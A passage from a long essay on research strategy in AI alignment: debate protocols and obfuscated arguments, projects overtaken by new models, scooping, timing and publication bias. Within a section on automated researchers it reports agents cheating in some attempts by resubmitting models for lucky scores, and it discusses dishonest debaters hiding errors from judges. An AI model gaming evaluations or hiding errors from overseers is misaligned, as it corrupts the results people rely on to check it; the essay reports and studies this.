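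2. One claim is false, but finding out which one means finding the divisor. That could take far more computing than either debater has.
3. The honest debater knows that the argument is wrong but can't say where. The judge has time to follow only one range, so the honest debater has to guess and is right 1% of the time. The debaters must then split that range further until the judge can check a piece, and the honest debater has to guess again at every split.
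4. Cross-examination doesn't help, because the dishonest debater doesn't know where the error is either.
5. If the judge accepts arguments in which nobody finds an error, the dishonest debater nearly always wins. If the judge rejects them, an honest debater with a long, correct argument loses too, because any opponent can say that it must contain an error somewhere.

In this example the honest debater could show the judge one of the quick tests. For a question such as whether a complicated plan is safe, there may be no short argument on either side. Suppose a judge thinks half of all 100-step arguments contain one error. If a random check of one step finds nothing wrong, the judge's probability that the argument is flawed falls only from 50% to 49.7%.

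This threatened the whole approach, because people need debate most for questions that require long arguments. Christiano had also developed iterated amplification. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that this method trains a system on hard questions by combining answers to easier ones. Barnes and Christiano thought the same problem might limit iterated amplification.

### Changing the rules

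The original theory allowed debaters unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could always find the error. Real systems have limited computing power. In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras changed the rules in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* so that an honest debater with limited computing power can win even against an opponent with much more.

One system writes out a complete calculation in steps that a person could judge. The other disputes one step, and the judge examines only that step. If the honest debater can run the whole calculation, it can also find the first mistake in an opponent's version. In the prime number example, the honest debater would have to search all 100 ranges, so the method works only when such a search is feasible.

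An AI system may reach a conclusion quickly by steps that another AI can follow but a person can't. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version of the argument that a person can judge may be too long for the system to produce. The debaters would then have to break the problem into smaller parts and explore only one path through them, which again lets an error stay hidden.

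In 2025 Brown-Cohen and his colleagues proposed a protocol called prover-estimator debate for this harder case. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones. The estimator only has to give the probability that each smaller claim is true, not find the false one. The prover then chooses one of the smaller claims and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

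In the prime number example, the estimator could give each range a 99% chance of containing no divisor. The dishonest prover can't exploit these estimates, because it doesn't know which range contains the divisor. If the 100 chances were independent, the probability that every claim is true would be only about 37%, so the judge would have no reason to accept the argument, even though no one can locate the error.

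The change also makes some true claims impossible to defend. Suppose the number is prime and the estimator again gives each range 99%. Every estimate is now one percentage point too low, an error that an estimator could easily make by accident. The protocol therefore requires a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion hardly changes when all the estimates shift a little. A chain of 100 steps that must all be true is unstable. An argument from 100 independent pieces of evidence is much more stable if about 80 of them support the conclusion and the conclusion needs only a majority.

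| Protocol | What an honest debater needs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | Enough computing to find the error in any false argument | Real systems have too little |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Enough computing to work through every step a person would judge | The steps may be too numerous |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | About as much computing as its opponent | True claims need stable arguments |

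### Results from 2026

According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), the guarantees of prover-estimator debate also hold only on average, not for every question, and they rely on a weaker account than earlier work did of how the two players will settle into their best strategies. The paper offers a protocol that is easier to run and analyse but covers exactly the same class of stable problems, so it doesn't help with the long chains of reasoning that the 2025 protocol excludes. Nobody has shown how many of the questions that matter for AI safety have stable arguments.

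Other researchers have tried to do without the second debater. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), the judge questions one system and returns it to an earlier saved state before every question, so the system can't adjust its answer to fit earlier questions and answers. The researchers tested this on a toy problem with 50 images selected to meet the theory's robustness assumption. On the largest problems, checking took less work than computing the answer directly, but the system being checked had to do about 60 times as much. The researchers also point out that the judge in this test could have estimated the answer without help by sampling parts of the image.

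Two papers describe how debate can reveal information that should stay secret, a limit unrelated to hidden errors. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) extends an impossibility proof to debate, showing that in its model, a debate with an efficient honest opponent cannot in general keep the prover's key evidence secret. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that debaters who are honest and obey the rules can still disclose information they shouldn't.

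Experiments give debate some practical support. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* summarises three studies in which judges were more accurate with two debaters than with a single AI or human adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. However, beating a single adviser on average is a much lower standard than the one Barnes and Christiano set when they looked for any strategy that would let a dishonest debater win.

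### Why others could continue with debate

Barnes and Christiano had no solution in 2020 either, but they described the obstacle precisely enough for others to prove or disprove that a new protocol avoided it. MIRI's announcement the same year included no comparable problem for other researchers to work on.

Describing an obstacle gives outsiders a problem to solve, which a statement that the leaders have lost hope doesn't do. This difference can matter even if each outsider has poor odds. If ten groups read about an obstacle and each has an independent 5% chance of finding a way around it, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%.

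MIRI's public work makes the comparison fairer because it came from the same organisation. Logical induction and the other published parts of agent foundations remained available after the team left, so anyone, including its members, could build on them. If the private programme still contains anything of value, only the people who saw that work can use it.

Two cases can't show that stating an obstacle precisely was what saved debate. Debate may have been easier to repair because it borrowed its tools from complexity theory, a mature branch of computer science, whereas MIRI was trying to invent its basic concepts. Geoffrey Irving co-wrote the original debate proposal and both of the later protocols, so the repair wasn't made only by newcomers. A precise statement can also reveal that an idea is hopeless, as the proofs about contrast-consistent search did for the main argument behind that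 method. Either result helps researchers decide whether to continue.

### Did the field give up on deep theory too soon?

Richard Ngo objected to Google DeepMind's demand for an early payoff. In *What just happened?* (2026), he argues that alignment began as a hard scientific problem and that most researchers have since settled for improving existing systems step by step. He thinks major scientific advances come from new concepts, and that agent foundations is the only part of the field that consistently looks for them. He now works in agent foundations himself, although he was fairly dismissive of it for his first five years in AI safety.

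Ngo blames funding more than failed research. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the field, gave $3.75 million to MIRI, almost $10 million to university groups and $30 million to OpenAI. An Open Philanthropy staff member argued that agent foundations had not gained much support among AI researchers. Ngo replies that those researchers did not yet take the danger seriously, so their opinion was a poor guide.

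This may explain why agent foundations stayed small, but not why MIRI abandoned its private programme, since its leaders lost hope while they could still pay for the work. Soares wrote in 2018 that money had become less of a constraint, and in 2020 MIRI had raised enough to skip its usual winter fundraiser.

Several replies to Ngo question whether deep theory can succeed. One commenter expects intelligence to be too complicated for theories like those in physics. Ngo answers that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or about life before Darwin. He argues that messy subjects and subjects not yet understood look alike to the people studying them, and that betting on messiness has been a mistake in many fields, though not all. Another commenter, whose work led to a well-known result in agent foundations, calls the subject an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and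 philosophy but sees little connection between it and the AI systems that companies are now building.

The commenters also disagree about whether theory has to come first. One pointed out that steam engines existed more than a century before thermodynamics. Another replied that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's research into heat. On this account, theory and engineering helped each other, so a theorist might learn more by studying real AI systems than by waiting for a complete theory.

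Wei Dai, an early contributor to decision theory in this community, doubts MIRI's strategic judgement because, he says, it once planned to build a safe superhuman AI with a small team. If he is right, neither MIRI's early confidence in its research nor its later loss of hope gives an outsider much evidence about whether deep theory can work.

### Signs of progress without experiments

Counting theorems can mislead researchers who use it as a substitute for an experiment. Ngo points out that, until recently, most theorists of reinforcement learning studied very simple settings in which a program can list every possible situation. They could prove more there, but they learned little about realistic systems. Debate researchers run a similar risk if they keep refining protocols for stable arguments and most of the important arguments turn out to be unstable.

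RESI, a new institute for the theory of AI safety, has published a broader list of what it counts as progress. The list includes rigorous definitions, proofs of what is and isn't possible under stated assumptions, new mechanisms with useful guarantees, results on how guarantees combine, and working demonstrations. An outsider can check all of these, and debate theorists have produced several since 2020.

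Forecasts can also help check how fast a project is progressing. In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Scott Garrabrant took over from Soares in predicting how much progress MIRI would make that year in each area of its alignment research. Repeated missed predictions would be a warning, provided people outside the team can judge what counts as progress.

A theoretical team can also write a kill criterion. Suppose two researchers want a form of debate that works for chains in which every step must be true. They could give themselves four months to prove that their protocol works for chains of only two levels, or to find a counterexample. The small case must keep the feature that makes the full problem hard, which here is an error that neither debater can locate. A two-week limit would be too short, because the first partial repair of debate took about three years. If they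 have neither a proof nor a counterexample after four months, they could publish the smallest case they can't settle and move to another problem.

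## Projects overtaken by new models, rival teams or a changed field

A project can lose its value even if its method works and its team has made no serious mistake. In the rule pV > rT, outside events can sharply reduce V, the value of success, while p, the chance of success, stays the same.

| What happens | Sign | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| A new model makes the problem easy or the test obsolete | The model passes most of the test, or no longer shows the behaviour under study | Rerun the main experiment on the new model within days and keep only the questions that survive |
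| Another team publishes first | A paper answers the same question in a similar way | Finish if little work remains or the first result needs checking, and otherwise build on it |
| The field stops needing the answer | Nobody can name a decision that the answer would change | Stop, save the work and note what would make it useful again |

### A new model changes the problem

In *Retrospective* (2023), Søren Elverlin explains why he closed the start-up AISafety.com. He and three colleagues had planned to automate office work for companies with the language model GPT-3 and receive data for alignment research in return. They had noticed that GPT-3 failed at tasks that needed some strategic sense. For example, when a customer asks for delivery slightly earlier than the company can manage, a human employee might see a large profit and depart from the usual procedure, but the team could not get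 GPT-3 to do the same. Elverlin suspected that language models in general could not reason strategically, which would have affected estimates of when they would become dangerous.

In November 2021 he gave the company a 20% chance of success. He invested $55,000 of his own money, drew no salary and also received a $50,000 grant. One large company paid $1,300 a month for a preliminary project and seemed eager for the full project.

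By mid-April 2023, after 18 months, he faced three obstacles. The customer's own automation department had started a competing project, and he concluded that the customer would choose it. Microsoft was planning to build language models into its Office programs. Experiments with GPT-4 suggested that GPT-3 had failed because of its limited abilities, not because language models lack strategic reasoning, so the planned research was unlikely to find anything interesting.

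Elverlin blames both rapid advances in language models and the ordinary difficulties of start-ups. GPT-4 made the research question obsolete, but he could have lost his customer whatever technology he used. One reader suggested that he could have started by doing the customer's work by hand to see whether anyone would buy the service. Elverlin agreed that this might have let the company fail faster, which he calls "highly desirable".

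He could also have checked the research question early by comparing the different sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered. If the larger versions handled the delivery problem better than the smaller ones, the next model would probably do better still. Anyone who studies a weakness of current models can make this comparison in the first week.

Tests can become outdated just as quickly. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR released an expanded set of tasks on 29 January 2026, and acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the latest models already failed relatively few of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* called the set "now nearly saturated". According to *We're actually running out of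 benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 could reliably do all but about a dozen of the tasks. METR had also worked with the research organisation Epoch on another set, MirrorCode, which models seemed to have partly saturated during its development, according to a METR researcher's reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*.

When a model fails only a few of a test's tasks, its score depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. A team can check whether its own test is becoming too easy by analysing the data in two reasonable ways. If the results differ much more for the newest model than for older ones, the team needs harder tasks.

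Better tools disrupted another METR project because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Using data from February to June 2025, METR had found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. That August, it began a larger experiment in which developers submitted tasks and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed.

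On 24 February 2026, METR (2026) announced that its data were unreliable. Developers from the first study now seemed to work 18% faster with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. The true gain was probably larger, because the tasks missing from the data were those on which developers expected AI to help most. METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

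METR kept its research question and began changing the study design. Its options included shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and randomizing by developer instead of by task. The pivot was sensible because the new tools had made the original measurement unreliable and the question more important. Elverlin was right to stop, since GPT-4 had largely answered his question.

Some projects can prepare for new models from the start. Spinellis reports in *Empirical software research in the age of AI* that the Microsoft researcher Emerson Murphy-Hill, in a 2026 keynote, advised designing studies that update themselves when new tools appear, or studying people instead of tools. An alignment team can follow the first suggestion by writing its experiment as a program that takes the model's name as an input. It can then find out within a day whether a result still holds for a new model.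 The team may also find better questions to study with the new model, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team did when it changed direction.

### Another team publishes first

Researchers fear losing a race to publish, but few have measured how much it harms them. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures this using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require scientists to upload a structure before publishing a paper on it, and the archive usually hides the structure until the paper comes out, two to six months later. Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which at least two teams uploaded the same or a very similar protein before the first structure became public.

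The losing teams had already finished their work, so the comparison measures only the credit they lost by coming second. The winners were hard to predict, though chance did not decide every race, and Hill and Stein adjusted for differences between the teams. They found that losing made publication 2.6% less likely and a place in a top-ten journal nearly 20% less likely. The losing papers received 21% fewer citations than the winning ones, or 44% of the two papers' combined total.

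Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists to imagine finishing a very promising project and then being scooped by a paper in *Science*. The middle column below covers the real races most like that scenario.

| | All projects | Most comparable projects | What researchers expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing a race before publication | 3% | 8% | 27% |
| Chance that the losing paper gets published | 85% | 98% | 67% |
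| Loss of citations compared with the winner | 21% | 14% | 59% |

Researchers who overestimate how much value a paper loses when a rival team publishes first can abandon projects too early. Suppose a paper would have been worth five months of ordinary work to its author and needs three more months to finish. If publishing second removes 59% of that value, about two months' worth remains and the author should stop. If it removes 21%, about four months' worth remains and the author should finish.

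Scooped papers released within a month of the winner's lost no citations, but those released eight months later lost about half. Scooped scientists within seven years of their first publication received 34% fewer citations to their later work over the next five years, compared with 16% fewer for more experienced scientists. A supervisor may therefore underestimate how much being scooped harms a student.

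Some teams lost the race after collecting their data but before finishing the analysis. Those that continued took 1.4 years longer than teams that had already uploaded a structure. They added more proteins, wrote more about what the proteins do, and often used the winner's structure to work out their own. Their papers received 28% fewer citations than the winners'. Teams that gave up at this stage do not appear in the data, so the 28% figure may be too optimistic for a team still deciding. Still, changing the angle within a topic is a small shift and carries only a small pivot penalty.

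The penalty for publishing second may be smaller in alignment. A protein has one correct structure, whereas two alignment teams asking the same question will often use different models, data and measures. Citations also measure credit, and a second result can be useful to the field even if its authors get little credit for it.

Hill and Stein (2024) argue in *Race to the Bottom* that the most promising projects attract the most competitors, so scientists rush them and do them worst. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that scientists in the most competitive protein races uploaded their findings two months faster than those working on lower-priority proteins, but produced significantly lower-quality work.

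Suppose an AI company will adopt a monitoring method only if it is at least 75% sure that the method works, and the first paper has made it 60% sure. A second team's experiment would give a positive result 90% of the time if the method works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. A positive result would raise the company's confidence to 87%, and a negative one would lower it to 16%. The second experiment is worth finishing because it can change the company's decision.

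A replication is worth much less if the second team reused the first team's code, since both results could then come from the same bug. Once a computer has checked a proof of a theorem, a second proof adds no confidence, although a simpler one may still teach people something.

### The field stops needing the answer

Researchers can lose interest in a question without anyone announcing it, which makes the change harder to notice than a rival's paper. A team that set out in early 2024 to lower the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders by a few per cent could have succeeded a year later, just as Google DeepMind's team was discouraging such work.

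The team can ask the people it expects to use the result what they would do if the answer were yes and what they would do if it were no. If they would do the same thing either way, the project has lost its practical purpose. It may still be worth finishing for what it explains, but the team should then judge it on that basis.

A question can also become unpopular while people still need the answer. In *Dear researchers*, Henley (2026) asks which important problems software researchers have abandoned to work on AI, and offers a parallel from medicine. In the early 1900s, many researchers studied bacteriophage therapy, which uses viruses to kill bacteria. Most Western researchers dropped it once they had antibiotics, and interest returned as bacteria became resistant to the drugs.

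Antibiotics removed the need only while they worked. A team that stops a project because of a substitute should therefore write down which substitute it is relying on. For instance, it might shelve a method for reading a model's internal activity because people can learn enough from the model's written reasoning. It should reconsider if newer models stop producing that reasoning.

### What automated researchers can already do

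AI systems can now overtake a project by doing the research themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested this on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and giving in to disguised harmful requests. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, apply it to a small open model for about 30 minutes and receive the model's scores on three to five benchmarks, without ever seeing the test questions.

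Chen and colleagues measured how far each method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They report that the best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success), 82% for deception and 26% for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). In all ten cases, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had no information about. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

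For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. They also found that 30 runs started from a human idea performed similarly to 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

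The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of about 10 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The researchers also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model hoping for a lucky score. None of the reported methods came from those attempts.

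In a smaller experiment that came closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65% in simulated audits, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released.

These results weaken the case for a common type of project, the search for a better training method for a problem that already has several good benchmarks. A researcher who plans to spend six months on such a search should let agents try first, then use their best method as the baseline to beat. At the reported $4 an hour, running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the computing for training.

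The results are much weaker evidence about which problems to study, because people chose the ten problems, selected and checked the benchmarks, and wrote the rules. When agents trained against only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise. Such agents also have nothing to optimise if a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark, and they get little feedback if it appears only after days of work. People should still begin projects on such failures, and on questions where human judges can't reliably recognise a right answer, such as what information a model contains but doesn't output.

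Building benchmarks is attractive because agents can use a good one immediately, but this advantage may not last. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* cites Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, who thinks tests of models are among the easier safety work to automate. He expects threat analysis to be harder to automate, along with interpretability work that depends on new insights.

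### Starting now or waiting for better tools

If research tools keep improving, a project that starts later may finish first. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked this out in 1999 for astronomers who wanted to buy a computer. Suppose a project would take N months with today's tools, and that tools double in speed every d months. A team that waits s months and then keeps the tools of its starting date will finish after

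s + N · 2^(−s/d)

months. The waiting time that makes this total smallest is

s = (d / ln 2) · ln(N ln 2 / d).

If the formula gives a negative number, which happens whenever N is below d / ln 2, the team should start at once. The threshold was 26 months for computers that doubled in speed every 18 months. *Computational Asteroseismology*, which describes a large calculation on a purpose-built computer, reports that the project fell below the threshold, so its builders had been right not to wait.

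If tools double research speed every year, delaying the start only helps projects that would take more than 17.3 months with today's tools. Most alignment projects are shorter than that and should start immediately. A 24-month project that must keep its original tools should wait 5.7 months before starting. The work then takes 17.3 months, so the project finishes 23.0 months from now, about one month sooner than if it had started immediately.

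Few research teams have to keep their original tools, though. If a team adopts better ones as they arrive, it completes the project after T months, where

(d / ln 2) · (2^(T/d) − 1) = N.

| 24-month project | Finishes if it starts now | Finishes if it starts 5.7 months late |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the tools of its starting date | 24.0 months | 23.0 months |
| Adopts better tools as they arrive | 15.1 months | 17.7 months |

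The team should therefore start now and make its tools easy to replace, which saves far more time than waiting. Waiting is also risky because tools may stop improving. *Simulations* (2012) says that the trend in computer speed is an extrapolation and will fail at some point, and the same applies to research tools. If the team had fixed tools, waiting would gain it one month if the trend continued but lose it 5.7 months if tools stopped improving. It would have to be about 85% sure that the trend would continue for waiting to save time on average.

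Waiting makes more sense for a team that has other work to do. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* recommends writing a detailed plan for a project that needs a lot of engineering, then working on something else until AI agents can carry it out. It suggests that finishing ten small projects in six months and then the big one in two more would often be better than working for seven months on the big one alone.

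The order in which a researcher does projects matters only if tools speed up some work more than other work. Suppose a researcher has two projects that would each take 12 months today. One is engineering, which gets twice as fast every year, and the other is conceptual work, which doesn't speed up at all. Both projects take a total of 21.1 months if the engineering comes first and 17.2 months if it comes second, so the researcher should begin with the work that new tools will help least.

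The date when people will use the answer can determine whether a project should wait for better tools. *Postponing research can sometimes be the optimal decision* gives the example of a study on how to exploit Uranus's natural resources. If better tools could produce the answer before anyone can travel there, starting now gains nothing. But if a company will choose its safety measures in six months, a study postponed to next year because it would be faster then will arrive too late to influence that choice.

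People may not finish long theoretical projects before AI systems take over much of the research. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argues that even very incomplete theories are worth developing, since people could later direct AI systems to continue them. One commenter thinks short timelines still make such work about a tenth as useful, and suspects that theorists like the argument because it lets them carry on. Another points out that AI systems will pursue a theory only if whoever controls them considers it worthwhile.

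If Nesov is right, theorists should leave their AI successors a statement of the unsolved problem that is precise enough to check proposed solutions against, as Barnes and Christiano did for other debate researchers.

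## Publishing null results and postmortems

Researchers deciding whether to continue a project need to know how similar projects have gone, and they learn most of this from papers. If teams publish their successes but not their failures, every popular method looks better than it is. This is called publication bias.

Suppose twenty teams each test a useless method at the usual 5% significance level. On average, one will get a positive result by chance, and the probability that at least one does is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If teams publish only successes, readers will typically see one paper reporting that the method works and none reporting that it doesn't.

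A reader might give the method a 50% chance of working and assume that a test would detect a working method 80% of the time. A positive result is then 16 times as likely if the method works, so the paper raises the reader's estimate to 94%. The other nineteen results would have lowered it almost to zero.

Each of the nineteen unsuccessful teams knows about its own null result and the published success. By the same calculation, it should still give the method a 77% chance of working, so it may spend weeks looking for a bug that doesn't exist. Unpublished null results can also make people leave good projects too early. In the rule pV > rT, r depends on how promising the alternatives look, and they can look too promising because a team knows all of its own failures but mostly hears about other people's successes.

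### How many null results go missing

The clearest measurement of publication bias comes from the social sciences. In *Publication bias in the social sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) traced 221 studies from a US programme that runs survey experiments for researchers. They could count unpublished studies too because the programme had a record of every study. About 60% of the studies with strong results were published, compared with 20% of those with null results, according to EASE's *Publication bias in social sciences* (2014).

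Franco and colleagues found that researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up a strong result than a null one, so journal rejections can't have caused most of the gap in publication between the two. According to Neil Malhotra of Stanford GSB, nine of the researchers with null results moved on to other experiments, and two eventually published papers that supported their original hypotheses with different evidence.

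Publication rates like these can mislead a reader who counts papers. Suppose a field tests 100 ideas, of which 10 work, and its tests give positive results for 80% of the working ideas and 5% of the others. On average, it will get 12.5 positive and 87.5 null results. If teams publish 60% of the positive results and 20% of the null ones, 30% of the published results will be positive, although only 10% of the ideas work.

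*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed attempts to solve the equations of fluid flow faster with neural networks. Of the 82 papers it found that compared a network's speed with that of standard software, 76 reported that the network was faster. But 60 of those 76 used a weak baseline. Some ran the standard software at a much higher accuracy than the network achieved, which made the software needlessly slow.

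McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard software did better in seven. One network that its developers had reported as 12 times faster than the standard software turned out to be at least 35 times slower. In a separate sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 gave only positive results, 12 gave both positive and negative results, and none gave only negative results.

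McGreivy and Hakim also examined 60 papers on a type of network that specialists know is slower than standard software. Five mentioned relative speed in the abstract, compared with 61 of the 76 papers that reported beating standard software. Part of this difference arises because the review included those 76 papers only if they compared speeds somewhere. Still, 53 of the 60 papers never mentioned the comparison, so a newcomer could read them without learning that the method is slow. McGreivy and Hakim covered one specialised area and describe their findings as evidence, but not proof, that results are missing.

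A journal agrees to publish a registered report before anyone knows the study's result. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites Scheel and colleagues, who found positive results in 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports. Publication bias may not explain the whole difference, because researchers may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses.

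Alignment research has no comparable count. A funder or fellowship programme could produce one, since it has a list of every project it supported and could ask what became of each.

### Where to publish a null result

Several outlets welcomed null results in 2026. ICBINB ("I Can't Believe It's Not Better") runs workshops on promising ideas that disappointed, and the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP (2026) covers natural language processing. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) sets out its standards in its *Acceptance Criteria*. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026), the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge selects studies that test other people's published results. NeurIPS (2026) also introduced a "Negative Results" label for main-track papers.

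| Outlet | What it asks of a null result | Activity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ICBINB | A precise problem, a solution from earlier research, the measured outcome and an investigation of why it failed | Workshop at the ICLR conference, Rio de Janeiro, April |
| Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP | Up to four pages, for instance on a reasonable idea that failed, with a possible explanation | Seventh workshop, Budapest, October |
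| TMLR | Convincing evidence and a lesson that some readers would want | Reviews papers all year |
| Reproducibility challenge | Prior acceptance by the journal above | First year as an official NeurIPS track, Sydney, December |
| NeurIPS main track | Deeper analysis and a surprising result | First year of the label |
| Alignment Forum | No formal requirements for a null result | Open all year |

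Formal outlets increasingly want authors to explain why something failed. In its 2020 call for papers, ICBINB preferred that authors explain a failure but called this "not essential". By 2026 it expected full papers to investigate the cause, though it still accepted two-page papers that only described a challenge and the negative outcome.

NeurIPS sets a higher standard, telling reviewers that a failed experiment isn't enough and that the result must contradict a popular belief. The critique of contrast-consistent search would have been a good fit, since it used both proofs and experiments to challenge a promising method. But a careful study showing that a widely doubted idea fails would not qualify, so the conference's papers could still give a distorted picture of what works.

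The journal TMLR tells reviewers not to reject a paper because its method is not new or doesn't beat the best existing one. But reviewers can reject a class project that merely reruns someone else's experiments and teaches readers nothing general. A paper can earn TMLR's reproducibility certificate only if it adds something beyond verification, such as new baselines or analysis.

Joelle Pineau started the reproducibility challenge in 2018 as a small community experiment. NeurIPS now says that it values failures to reproduce a result as much as confirmations. But NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) restricts the track to studies of claims from papers published in 2025 or later, so a team whose own new idea failed needs a different outlet.

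In *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that reviewers are often indifferent to criticism of earlier work, and that some have ties to the work being criticized. In one of their examples, a researcher found that a new training algorithm had beaten a standard one only because the new algorithm's developers had tuned the standard one badly. The researcher thought the field would not value a paper about this and reported it only on Twitter.

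Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a refutations track in a NeurIPS position paper. The conference's 2026 calls don't list one, although the new label and the reproducibility track partly serve the same purpose. One objection is that refutations can be wrong too. In a case they mention, critics reported that a defence against attacks on image classifiers did not work, then had to revise their conclusions after finding errors in their own experiments. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest giving the original researchers a formal role in the review.

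The Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, suits results that are too small for a paper. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, has used it for replications and negative results that fell below its usual standard for publication. Readers can respond within hours, but nobody has to check a post before it appears.

### Is a failure worth reporting without an explanation?

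Steinhardt is doubtful about unexplained negative results because, he argues, one attempt tests very few of the ways to carry out an approach. Readers may wrongly dismiss the whole approach, so on this view a team should publish a negative result only once it can explain why the attempt failed.

*Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter et al., 2024) replies that other teams will waste time and computing repeating failures they haven't heard about. Lee adds that language models have made large collections of failure reports practical to search. That argument is untested, and Lee also warns that a large number of careless reports could be worse than none.

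Unexplained failures can be informative together even if each one is weak evidence. In the earlier example, where one in ten implementations of a sound approach works, a single failure hardly changed a 50% belief in the approach. Failures of twenty unrelated implementations would lower it to 11%. A team can draw that conclusion only if all twenty reports are available and it would have heard about any success.

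A single report's benefit depends on how readers interpret it. Suppose a report takes a week to write, and five other groups later consider the same idea. Each has a 10% chance of trying nearly the same implementation, which would take two months. If all five read the report, it saves an average of one month of work in total (5 × 0.1 × 2), about four times as long as it took to write.

Now suppose the report also makes each of the five groups 5 percentage points more likely to drop the whole approach, and that dropping it loses four months' worth of results on average. The expected loss is also one month (5 groups × 0.05 × 4 months), so the report does more harm than good once we include the week spent writing it. A team that can't explain its null result should still publish, but to reduce this risk it should describe exactly what it tried and avoid a title such as "Probes cannot detect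 planted flaws".

Publishing a failure also helps competitors. Karl and colleagues cite a model by Bobtcheff and colleagues (2021) in which researchers themselves benefit from a practice of publishing negative results, unless competition is too fierce. Alignment researchers who mainly want somebody to solve the problem have less reason to keep quiet about failures than two companies racing for a patent.

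### What makes a null result informative

A null result is strong evidence against a method only if the test would probably have given a positive result had the method worked. The test needs enough runs to detect the expected effect and a positive control, which is a known effect it should find, such as the planted signal described earlier.

The table shows how much a null result should lower a 50% belief that a method works, assuming a useless method passes the test 5% of the time. In the middle row, there is a 30% chance of a bug that would make any method fail.

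| Test | Belief after a null result |
|---|---|
| Detects a working method 11% of the time | 48% |
| Detects a working method 80% of the time, but may have a bug | 31% |
| Detects a working method 80% of the time, and a positive control has ruled out the bug | 17% |

In the earlier example, five runs per method gave an 11% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points. A team that publishes a null result from so few runs without stating the number could persuade others to abandon a method it has hardly tested.

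A new method that only ties with its baseline has clearly failed if the baseline is weak, but it may be good and just unnecessary if the baseline is strong. If the baseline is nearly perfect, as the linear probe was in Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests, no method could have beaten it by much. The report should therefore give the baseline's score, the best possible score and how much each method was tuned.

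Lee proposes sorting failures into three types: flawed methods, sound experiments that found no effect, and cases where nobody can tell which of these happened. Most short alignment projects probably belong in the last group. Saying so would help readers more than a confident but untested explanation.

### Three postmortems of small projects

A postmortem can report what a paper on a null result usually leaves out, such as why the team started, what it spent and when it began to have doubts. Three short accounts from alignment research differ greatly in how much of this they include.

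*My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (Boris the Brave, 2025) describes three projects from a sabbatical spent learning about AI safety. One investigated whether language models multiply numbers with a trick similar to one they use for addition. Boris found a pattern in a model's internal activity that tracked the logarithm of a number, but removing it had no significant effect, so the model may not have been using it to multiply.

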